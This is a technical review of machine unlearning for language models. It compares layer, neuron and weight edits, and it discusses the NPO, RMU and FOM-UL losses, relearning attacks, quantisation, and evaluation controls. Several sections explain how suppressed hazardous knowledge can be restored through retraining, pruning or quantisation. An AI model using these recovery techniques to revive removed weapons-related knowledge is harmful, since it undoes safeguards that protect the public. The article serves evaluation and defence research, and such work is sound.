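# Choosing Which Model Components to Edit in Unlearning: Layers, Neurons or Weights, and What Survives Relearning

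## Unlearning and the parts of a language model that can be edited

Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For a large language model, that knowledge may be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model without the offending data would work, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request. Most methods instead continue training the existing model for a short while, on a loss that penalises the unwanted knowledge. Developers must choose whether this extra training may change all of the model's billions of weights or only a few whole layers, some thousands of neurons, or scattered single weights. Some experiments contradict the common view that edits to layers last while finer edits are easily undone.

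### The unlearning problem and its usual losses

Much of this research uses TOFU, a benchmark whose makers invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to remove the model's knowledge of some of these authors, say 10%. Their 400 pairs form the *forget set*, and the remaining 3,600 form the *retain set*, on which the model should stay as it was. *Utility* is how well the unlearned model still does on retained knowledge and general tasks. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared software library for such experiments, describes other benchmarks with the looser target of erasing a whole topic that the model picked up in its original training, with no list of the exact texts responsible.

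*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. With TOFU, researchers can train that model and compare the unlearned one with it. They usually cannot do this for hazardous knowledge from pretraining, so they have to rely on test questions.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the common form of the problem as a single minimisation:

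$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ for how heavily to penalize damage to retained knowledge. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The methods differ mostly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

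*Gradient ascent* reverses the usual training objective. It minimizes the forget loss $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which lowers the probability of the forget-set answers. This loss has no lower bound, so training keeps lowering that probability even after the model has stopped giving the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that utility soon dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. *Gradient difference* adds the retain loss to gradient ascent, which prevents some of the damage, but the forget loss still has no lower bound.

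*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) supplies the floor. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original. Let $q$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. For a positive constant $\beta$, set beforehand, the loss on that answer is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\big(1 + q^{\beta}\big)$$

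The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value gets a weight of about 0.18, so examples the model has already unlearned contribute much less to the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

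Fan and colleagues propose *SimNPO*, which drops NPO's frozen copy of the model and uses the answer's average log-probability per token. They argue that NPO's weights are all near 1 during the first pass over the data, so early NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues both add a retain loss to SimNPO, whereas *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain objective. This difference matters when comparing utility figures.

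In Fan and colleagues' experiment on TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, the model had a utility of 0.62 before unlearning. Utility fell to 0.00 with gradient ascent, 0.56 with gradient difference, 0.57 with NPO and 0.58 with SimNPO. They also tested whether the unlearned model's answers on the forget set differed statistically from those of a retrained model. The p-value (ideally 1) was 0.79 for NPO, 0.99 for SimNPO and below 10⁻⁸ for gradient difference. Gradient difference therefore kept most of the utility, but the resulting model was still far from the retrained one.

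*Representation misdirection* (RMU) acts on the model's internal state, whereas the other losses act on its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method, along with a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Training pushes the state at one chosen layer towards a multiple of a fixed random vector on forget-set text, and keeps it close to the original model's state on retain-set text. It updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing gives 25%), while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

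### The layer and the memories inside it

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a running state for each token, stored as a vector of numbers. Each *layer* adds to that state twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and then its MLP part (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token's state separately.

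Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a reading of the MLP that most work on targeted unlearning now takes for granted. Leaving out constant terms, they write the MLP's output as a sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming state and $f$ is a simple non-linear function, which in their model turns negative numbers into zero. Each term of the sum is one *neuron*. The activation $m_i$ measures how strongly the state matches the pattern in the neuron's key $k_i$, and the neuron adds its *value vector* $v_i$, multiplied by $m_i$, to the state. If a fact is stored in a specific place in the model, the natural guess is that it lies in a handful of these value vectors.

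The evidence for this guess is fairly strong for the keys. In a 16-layer model, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys and gave annotators the 25 text snippets that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key; one key near the output responded to text about television shows. The evidence is weaker for the values. In the upper layers, the word that a value vector promoted most matched the word that followed its key's top snippet up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance but still a small minority of neurons, and in the lower ten layers the match rate was close to zero.

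The same experiments also suggest that information is not stored neatly in individual neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the layer's output combined hundreds of contributions. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The key-value formula is still used, for example as the starting point of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

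The formula shows that training can suppress a fact in two ways. It can change the value vector, which holds the content, or it can change whatever determines the activation, so that the neuron no longer adds the content even though it is still stored. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hong and colleagues, which found that existing methods mostly do the second. This is one form of *shallow unlearning*, in which the output changes but the knowledge stays in the weights. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume MLPs are the main store of knowledge and leave attention out of their analysis. Editing a whole layer doesn't require this assumption, since it can change both the MLP and attention.

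### Every target is a mask

Whatever the loss, training proceeds in small steps down its gradient. Choosing what to edit means multiplying that gradient by a *mask* $M$, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\big(M \odot \nabla_\theta L\big)$$

Here $L$ is the unlearning loss, $\eta$ the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A mask of all ones is ordinary fine-tuning. Ones throughout layers 5, 6 and 7 and zeros elsewhere give a layer edit such as RMU's. For a neuron edit, the ones cover the incoming and outgoing weights of the selected neurons, or sometimes only their value vectors; for a weight edit they can fall anywhere. (Some common optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient, and the mask has to block that too if the frozen weights are to stay frozen.)

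The mask limits which weights training can change, but it does not alter the loss function. If the editable weights are downstream of where the model stores a fact, training can still lower the loss by making those weights cancel the fact before it reaches the output.

Many of these experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, an internal state of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons in each MLP. The attention part of a layer has 41,943,040 weights, in two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and two of 4,096 by 1,024. The second pair is smaller because the 32 attention heads share 8 sets of attention keys and values, which are separate from the MLP's keys and values. The MLP has 176,160,768 weights, in three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336. Two normalisation vectors add 8,192, so a layer has 218,112,000 weights, about four-fifths of them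 in the MLP.

The formula above has only keys and values, but Llama models have a third MLP matrix. They compute each activation by multiplying the results from two incoming vectors, with one result acting as a gate on the other. The architecture printout in *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) labels the three matrices gate, up and down. Each neuron therefore has two incoming vectors and one value vector, or 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. There are 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons.

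| Target in Llama-3.1-8B | Weights it may change | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One value vector | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| One neuron | 12,288 | 0.00015% |
| A tenth of all value vectors | about 188 million | 2.3% |
| One layer | about 218 million | 2.7% |
| Three layers, as in RMU | about 654 million | 8.1% |
| Everything | about 8.03 billion | 100% |

The 32 layers come to about 6.98 billion weights; the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back account for nearly all the rest.

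A fine-grained mask can still cover many weights. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues targeted the tenth of all value vectors shown in the table, which contains almost as many weights as a full layer. When they reproduced a method that scores single weights, they followed its original recipe and let it change 80% of the weights. "Neuron-level" and "weight-level" describe the unit of selection, so a comparison between a neuron edit and a layer edit is hard to interpret unless it also reports how many weights each could change.

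### The trade-off between small and large targets

The case for a small target is that weights which do not move cannot spoil anything. A little calculus shows how far this goes. Take one small step on the forget loss alone, and write $g_j$ for the gradient of the forget loss at weight $j$ and $r_j$ for that of the retain loss. To a first approximation the two losses change by

$$\Delta \ell_f \approx -\eta \sum_j M_j\, g_j^2, \qquad \Delta \ell_r \approx -\eta \sum_j M_j\, g_j r_j$$

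Every weight in the mask with a non-zero gradient helps the forgetting, because the square of its gradient is positive. A weight harms retained knowledge only where $g_j$ and $r_j$ have opposite signs. Freezing those weights protects retained knowledge but reduces forgetting. Freezing any others slows forgetting without protecting anything, and the remaining weights may have to move further to compensate. A small target spares other knowledge if it is well chosen, but its size alone guarantees little. RMU changed only three layers and barely moved the average MMLU score, but accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set.

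The other difficulty is that a model may hold several copies of a fact, producing it through different sets of neurons depending on how a question leads up to it. A narrow mask can then block one route and leave the others open. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that knowledge in these models is distributed and entangled, and that localised edits can isolate their target only approximately. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrasing of the questions raised scores on supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Missed copies could explain this result, but so could a single copy behind a poorly blocked route. A wider mask can reach more copies, but it also lets the update disturb more of the rest of the model. Researchers have tried to avoid this trade-off by locating the target more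 precisely, for instance with causal tracing and other localisation methods borrowed from model editing.

The mask applies only to the person doing the unlearning. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further with every entry of $M$ set to one. Unlearning leaves the frozen weights unchanged, so any knowledge in them remains, and the retrainer may only have to restore the connection between that knowledge and the output. Sometimes this takes no training. Shankar and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues pruned between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights in unlearned models and regained at least 10 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous knowledge with every method they tested.

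*The WMDP Benchmark* leaves retraining outside its threat model because a company serving a closed model can always apply unlearning last, just before release. It also acknowledges that RMU, which changes three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Applying unlearning last does not protect a model with open weights, since others can retrain it after release. How much knowledge returns under *relearning*, whether malicious or innocent, therefore has to be tested separately. Letting unlearning change more weights does not guarantee that less will return, because training has little effect once the loss is low enough, and some of those weights may have hardly changed.

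## Setting the relearning test before choosing what to edit

A low score on the forget set just after unlearning does not show whether the knowledge is gone or the unlearning was shallow. Comparing a layer edit with a neuron edit therefore requires a relearning test that can distinguish the two cases. The details of the test have to be settled before the comparison, because the choice of retraining text or when the model is measured can change which edit performs better.

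The simplest test is to train the unlearned model on the forget set again and measure how fast its score rises. But this training also teaches the facts, so the score would rise even if the model had lost them. There is no agreed speed above which the rise must be recovery rather than new learning.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining on one part of the forget set and testing on another. Their held-out relearning test goes as follows:

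1. Gather facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, and split them into five parts. (Each of their parts held 157 questions.)
2. Unlearn all five parts.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the parts, the set $T$.
4. Measure accuracy on the fifth part, the set $V$, which the model has not seen since unlearning.
5. Retrain the original model on $T$ in the same way and measure its accuracy on $V$, as a yardstick.

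If unlearning only suppressed answers of this kind, retraining on $T$ lifts the suppression, and the answers in $V$ tend to come back too because unlearning treated $T$ and $V$ alike. Retraining on $T$ could not restore the facts in $V$ if unlearning had removed them from the weights, because nothing in $T$ supplies them.

This reasoning fails if the facts overlap. The WMDP questions include near-duplicates, such as two that ask in almost the same words what "grunts" are in Covenant, a hacking tool. If one were in $T$ and the other in $V$, retraining on $T$ would teach the model the answer to both, and the experimenter would mistake it for recovered knowledge. Deeb and Roger filtered 3,260 WMDP questions down to 785 to prevent this. They also built a dataset of invented people with random birth years, so that no birth year can be inferred from the others. To check this, they retrained a model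 that had never learned any of the birth years. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

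$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the true answer been different, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

By this standard, current methods did badly. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts from Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, with RMU and by training on wrong answers, allowing accuracy on retained knowledge to fall by at most 5%. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models then reached more than 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On questions about the years of historical events, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge dropped to 25%, and retraining still largely restored the forgotten years.

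Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on $T$ might not recover $V$ even though $V$ was still stored. This is a particular concern for neuron and weight edits, which could suppress each fact through its own small group of weights.

### Relearning from harmless text

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model recovers from text that does not contain the answers. In one experiment, they unlearned ten TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a small model, with gradient ascent, then retrained it on questions about those authors, none of which mentioned a certain book. The model could again produce the book's title. The attack worked more than 70% of the time on lightly unlearned models, and less often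 after longer unlearning.

They also tried retraining on public information. They collected online articles on the general subjects of 15 WMDP questions, had a language model turn the articles into paragraphs of background knowledge, and made sure no paragraph answered a test question. GPT-4 then graded Zephyr-7B's free-form answers to 70 hazardous questions. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with NPO lowered the average to 1, and retraining on the background paragraphs raised it to 5.08. With gradient ascent, the average was 1.67 after unlearning and 5.2 after retraining.

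*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of the retraining text affects recovery less than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested. BLUR had found more recovery from closer topics, as would be expected if related text cues the lost knowledge. But its retraining sets differed in size, so one pass over a larger set meant more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter knowledge, *Lorem ipsum* filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

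They propose that relearning depends on how similar the retraining text is in form to the test questions. They measure similarity as $1 - d/\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)$, where $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn sentence $s_1$ into $s_2$, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. To separate form from topic, they tested whether unlearned models could give the full names of forgotten TOFU authors. One retraining set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces (similarity to the test questions 0.23). The other asked for the full names of different authors (0.45). After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered none of the names, however long it ran, while retraining on the second recovered them within a few steps.

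The names may have returned because TOFU's answers repeat stock phrases like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowered the probability of these phrases more than that of the names. Retraining on the same phrases with other names undid most of the suppression. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set in varied ways before unlearning, the names did not return in the same attack after 50 unlearning steps. Average utility on the retain set was also higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16.

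This TOFU experiment is good evidence that form matters. BLUR's own data is weaker evidence, because the similarity scores of its Harry Potter sets all lie between 0.17 and 0.19, too close together to explain much. Perhaps almost any further training loosens a shallow suppression, and text of the same form does it fastest. In either case, an attack that uses only related text can miss a weakness. Deeb and Roger's test is less exposed to this problem because $T$ and $V$ share the same multiple-choice format. Rigid wording in the forget set may also mislead localisation, because scores computed on that set may pick out the parts of the model that produce the wording instead of the parts that store the names.

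### Measures, and a worked recovery

Studies of relearning report several different quantities:

- Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. With four options it bottoms out near 25%, so a model at 25% has not necessarily "kept a quarter" of anything.
- Answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, usually per token so that long answers are not penalised. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, use it on held-out questions. It can register a partial return of knowledge before the model's first choice changes.
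- Extraction strength measures verbatim memory. If an answer has $n$ tokens and the model can complete it exactly once it has been given the first $k$, with $k$ as small as possible, the extraction strength is $1 - k/n$. A model that needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75.
- Leakage rate is the share of prompts to which the model's output contains the forgotten item, such as a name. The term varies: Hu and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of this kind, and Yoon and colleagues a "relearn success rate" that counts only the exact full name.
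- Recovery is the score on forgotten knowledge after relearning minus the score just after unlearning. Any of the other four can supply the score.

Take an invented model that answers 70% of held-out questions correctly before unlearning and 30% after it. An attacker retrains it for four epochs (passes over the retraining data), and its accuracy after each one is 45%, 60%, 57% and 50%. The best is 60%, so

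$$\text{recovery} = 60 - 30 = 30 \text{ percentage points}$$

Unlearning had cost the model 40 points, so the attack regained three quarters of the loss. Deeb and Roger would instead report the recovery rate, which they define as accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model reaches 75%, the rate is 60/75, or 80%. A model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 25/75, or 33%, from guessing. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses the same name for the share of unlearned items that an attack restores. Its attacks include quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision and needs no retraining. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

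Even with one formula, recovery can mislead. Here is the same model after edit A, next to two other invented edits:

| Accuracy (%) | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts, before unlearning | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Forgotten facts, after unlearning | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Forgotten facts, best after relearning | 60 | 66 | 26 |
| Recovery (points) | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| Retained facts, after unlearning (60 before) | 58 | 58 | 26 |

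Edit B has about half the recovery of Edit A because it had removed less knowledge to begin with, and its model knows more after the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving the model after every epoch of unlearning, attacking each saved copy, and comparing methods using copies with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts. Reporting the score after the attack alongside the recovery also helps, but Edit C has the best recovery figure and the lowest final score even though it has wrecked the model.

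### Equal utility and the attacker's best checkpoint

Edit C has real counterparts. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B that different methods had unlearned on WMDP. The RMU model recovered 27 points of accuracy. The gradient ascent and gradient difference models recovered about one point at most, but they had collapsed. Gradient ascent, for example, had raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models from three other methods also recovered almost nothing, because those methods had hardly changed the model and there was nothing to recover.

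Methods therefore have to be compared at equal utility. Otherwise the method that does the most general damage can score highest on durability, and a choice of layers or neurons can look good only because its settings were harsher. To control for this, Deeb and Roger cap lost accuracy at 5%, while Sondej and colleagues stop every method at the same amount of change on ordinary text.

The relearning attack has its own settings, and the result that matters is the worst one for the defender. An attacker who holds the weights can save the model at every step and keep the best copy. Recovery often peaks partway through retraining. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, attack success fell after 40 steps. In the invented example, measuring only the last epoch would lower the reported recovery from 30 points to 20. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and took the best of six epochs. Picking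 the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result somewhat, so scores for the comparison models need to be picked the same way. Deeb and Roger estimate the sampling error of their accuracies at up to 5.5 points, larger than some of the differences papers report between methods.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls forgetting *catastrophic* if performance on retained knowledge collapses along with performance on the forget set, and *reversible* if brief retraining restores the forget-set score to near its original level. The goal is irreversible forgetting that is not catastrophic.

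Their experiments show how little the score before relearning reveals. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open model, in 100 successive unlearning requests for scientific abstracts and computer code, and then retrained it on the forget set:

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, lower learning rate | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Retain set, lower learning rate | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
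| Forget set, six times higher rate | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Retain set, six times higher rate | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Both unlearned models looked ruined, but retraining restored the forget and retain scores of only one. Since this retraining used the forget set, the forget score could have recovered partly through new learning. New learning is a harder explanation to support for the retain score, because the retraining data did not include the retain set. Most of the retain-set knowledge must have survived in the weights while the model was failing nearly every question.

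The source and amount of retraining data also matter. In a similar run where unlearning had cut forget accuracy to zero, retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored it to 67%. Retraining on the same amount of retain-set or unrelated text restored almost none of it, but unrelated text equal in size to the whole forget set restored it to 66%. Paraphrased questions, jailbreak prompts and quantisation all left accuracy at zero, so an experimenter who used only these weaker attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

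Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception when they combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which scores individual weights and uses a mask to update only the influential ones. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a harsher run it fell to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because neither attack used any of the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of that set had been enough to undo unlearning. Accuracy on retained knowledge also fell by 10 to 14 points. They report no run with the same loss and attack but without the mask, so the result can't be attributed to the choice of weights.

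### Controls for a claim about location

To claim that an edit lasted because it changed the right part of the model, an experimenter needs comparison runs that differ only in which part is edited.

- A random target of the same size. If randomly chosen neurons do as well as the ones that a localisation method picked, the method contributed nothing. Drawing them from the same layers tests the choice of neurons; drawing them from the whole model tests the choice of layers too. One draw may be lucky, so it takes several.
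- The whole model, with a mask of all ones. A localised edit can beat a random one and still do worse than no mask at all.
- A deliberately wrong region, where the knowledge is known not to be. If editing there gives the same scores, the scores cannot be evidence that the edit reached the knowledge.
- The same loss throughout, with the same forget text, utility limit and attack. Yoon and colleagues changed durability considerably just by paraphrasing the forget set. The step size is an exception and needs tuning for each mask, since a smaller mask slows forgetting.

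Deeb and Roger ran a stress test close to the wrong-region control. They froze the second half of a model's layers and trained random birthdays into the first half until the model answered 98% correctly. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays using only the second. Removal appeared fairly selective, with accuracy falling to 35% on those birthdays and staying at 82% on the others. The weights that had learned the birthdays had not changed, and retraining on $T$ quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%.

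For ordinary facts, nobody knows for certain which region is wrong to edit. *LACUNA* (2026) offers a way around this by choosing which weights will store the knowledge before the model is trained on it.

### Knowledge inserted by fine-tuning

Facts planted by fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently than facts learned in pretraining. When Deeb and Roger ran their test on random birthdays without freezing any layers, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, compared with more than 88% for pretrained facts. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that unlearning can reverse. TOFU and MUSE, a similar benchmark built on news articles and books, have the same drawback, so Sondej and colleagues avoid them.

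The size of the effect is unclear. Deeb and Roger had only one inserted dataset, and RMU's recovery rate was high even there. An earlier version of that dataset accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and retraining did recover the information in that version. The TOFU attacks by Hu and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues also show that relearning can recover inserted knowledge. Recovery on TOFU is therefore good evidence that unlearning was shallow, while a lack of recovery is weaker evidence that the same edit would hold for pretrained knowledge. Location experiments are hard to run without planted facts, because only planting them reveals where the right weights are. A mask that passes on planted facts therefore still needs a test on something like WMDP.

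## Editing whole layers

RMU edits three layers chosen by empirical search, as Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KUDA*. Newer methods, such as FOM-UL, KUnBR and FIT, score each layer and train the ones that score highest. Their developers say that all three methods make forgotten knowledge harder to bring back, but they tested this in different ways. FOM-UL was tested by storing the weights at lower precision, KUnBR by retraining on part of the forget set, and FIT by retraining on text from outside the forget set.

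### Scoring layers by their gradients

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, introduce FOM-UL. It gives layer $\ell$, with weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$, the score

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L_f \rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(\ell)}} L_r \rVert_2 + \varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the length of the forget loss's gradient in that layer. The denominator is the length of the retain loss's gradient in the same layer, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the forget and retain gradients both have length 8 in one layer, but have lengths 6 and 2 in another. The scores are about 1 and 3, so FOM-UL ranks the second layer higher, although a step of the same size in the first would change the forget loss more.

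The method then runs as follows:

1. Score every layer of the original model on a small fixed sample of forget and retain text.
2. Keep the layers whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If more than $k$ layers pass, keep the $k$ highest.
3. Train only those layers. The loss has three parts: one makes the forget-set answers less likely, one pushes the model's predictions on forget-set prompts away from the original model's, and one preserves the retain set.
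4. Measure how much forget-set text the model still reproduces. If it is too much, add the layer with the next highest score and train again. The ranking stays as it was in step 1.

Ranjan and colleagues justify the ratio with a bound. An update of length at most $\rho$ to one layer can change the forget loss by at most $\rho$ times the length of the forget gradient, and the retain loss by at most $\rho$ times the length of the retain gradient. The ratio therefore compares the most forgetting that updating a layer could cause with the most it could harm performance on the retain data.

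Scoring layers by gradient length ignores the gradients' direction. If a layer's retain gradient is long but at right angles to its forget gradient, a small step along the forget gradient would barely affect retained knowledge, yet the layer would get a low score.

FOM-UL may also change far less than its name suggests. It trains only some of the matrices in the selected layers, and Ranjan and colleagues count 7 million trainable weights for Llama-2 7B. A full layer of that model has about 202 million weights, and a single attention matrix has 16.8 million, so the count is hard to reconcile with training whole matrices. If 7 million is right, this layer edit changes fewer weights than many neuron edits.

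### How many layers to edit

Ranjan and colleagues varied how many layers they edited, and where, in Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer model. They measured residual memorisation by giving the model the start of a forget-set text and scoring how much its continuation overlapped with the real one. They measured utility with a similar overlap score for answers to retain-set questions. Both scores run from 0 to 10.

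| Edited layers | Residual memorisation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| 1, near the output | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| 2, near the output | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| 4, middle to late | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| 8, mostly middle to late | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| 12, from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| 4, early only | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| Chosen by FOM-UL with expansion | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Editing a single late layer produced most of the fall in memorisation. Editing twelve layers instead of four lowered memorisation by only another 0.14 and reduced utility by 0.11. The first four layers were a poor target because editing them lowered memorisation only slightly and reduced the model's utility by more than a quarter.

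Most rows differ in both the number of layers edited and their depth, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Only the two four-layer edits have the same number of layers. Comparing them shows that depth mattered in this model, but not that the gradient score was needed to find the right depth. Four late layers picked at random might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

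The best evidence for FOM-UL's layer mask comes from runs that combined it with existing losses. When NPO with a retain loss updated the whole model, memorisation was 2.06 and utility was 2.36. Restricting the updates to FOM-UL's layers lowered memorisation to 1.58 and left utility nearly unchanged at 2.34.

Ranjan and colleagues also ran FOM-UL with only the retain part of the loss, so nothing in training opposed the forget set. Memorisation still fell from 5.80 to 2.28, about three quarters of the full method's drop, while utility rose to 4.62. Much of the forgetting may therefore be a side effect of further training on other text. This makes the low memorisation scores harder to interpret, because a model can stop reproducing a passage word for word and still keep its content.

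### Recovery through quantisation

Quantisation, which developers often use to save memory, can undo unlearning because it rounds the weights. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this with the usual rounding formula. With $N$ bits, the values between the smallest weight $w_{\min}$ and the largest $w_{\max}$ fall into $2^N$ buckets of width

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

and rounding replaces each weight by its bucket's value.

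If a matrix's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, 4-bit quantisation sorts them into 16 buckets, each 0.1 wide. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, so quantisation erases the change. With 8 bits, the buckets are 0.00625 wide and the two values stay distinct. If most of unlearning's changes are this small, a 4-bit copy of the unlearned model is close to a 4-bit copy of the original, and the unlearned knowledge comes back.

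Ranjan and colleagues treat half a bucket as the dividing line between changes that vanish and changes that survive, but this is only a rough guide. In the same matrix, a rounding boundary lies at 0.55, so a change from 0.54 to 0.56 survives although it is a fifth of a bucket, while a change from 0.46 to 0.54 vanishes although it is four fifths of one. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in a bucket of width $\Delta$, a change of size $\delta$ survives with probability $\delta/\Delta$, up to a maximum of 1.

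This may give layer edits an advantage. A method that spreads its changes over the whole model may move each weight very little, whereas one confined to a few layers has to move those weights further to achieve the same forgetting. Ranjan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. They compared FOM-UL with methods including SURE, which updates a sparse set of modules, and LUNAR, which redirects the model's internal activations.

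| Residual memorisation (5.80 before unlearning) | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, whole model | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 |
| NPO with retain loss, whole model | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 |
| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

FOM-UL did much better than the whole-model methods, but its memorisation score still almost doubled at 4 bits. SURE's score rose less and reached practically the same level. FOM-UL's advantage over SURE at 4 bits was in utility, where it scored 2.04 to SURE's 1.80.

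The direct evidence for the mechanism is shaky. Ranjan and colleagues report that 5.6% of the weights FOM-UL updated moved by at least half a bucket, compared with 0.9% for NPO on the whole model. But they also report a median change under FOM-UL of 1.18 times half a bucket, which would mean that at least half of the weights moved by half a bucket or more. At least one of these figures must be wrong or not match its definition.

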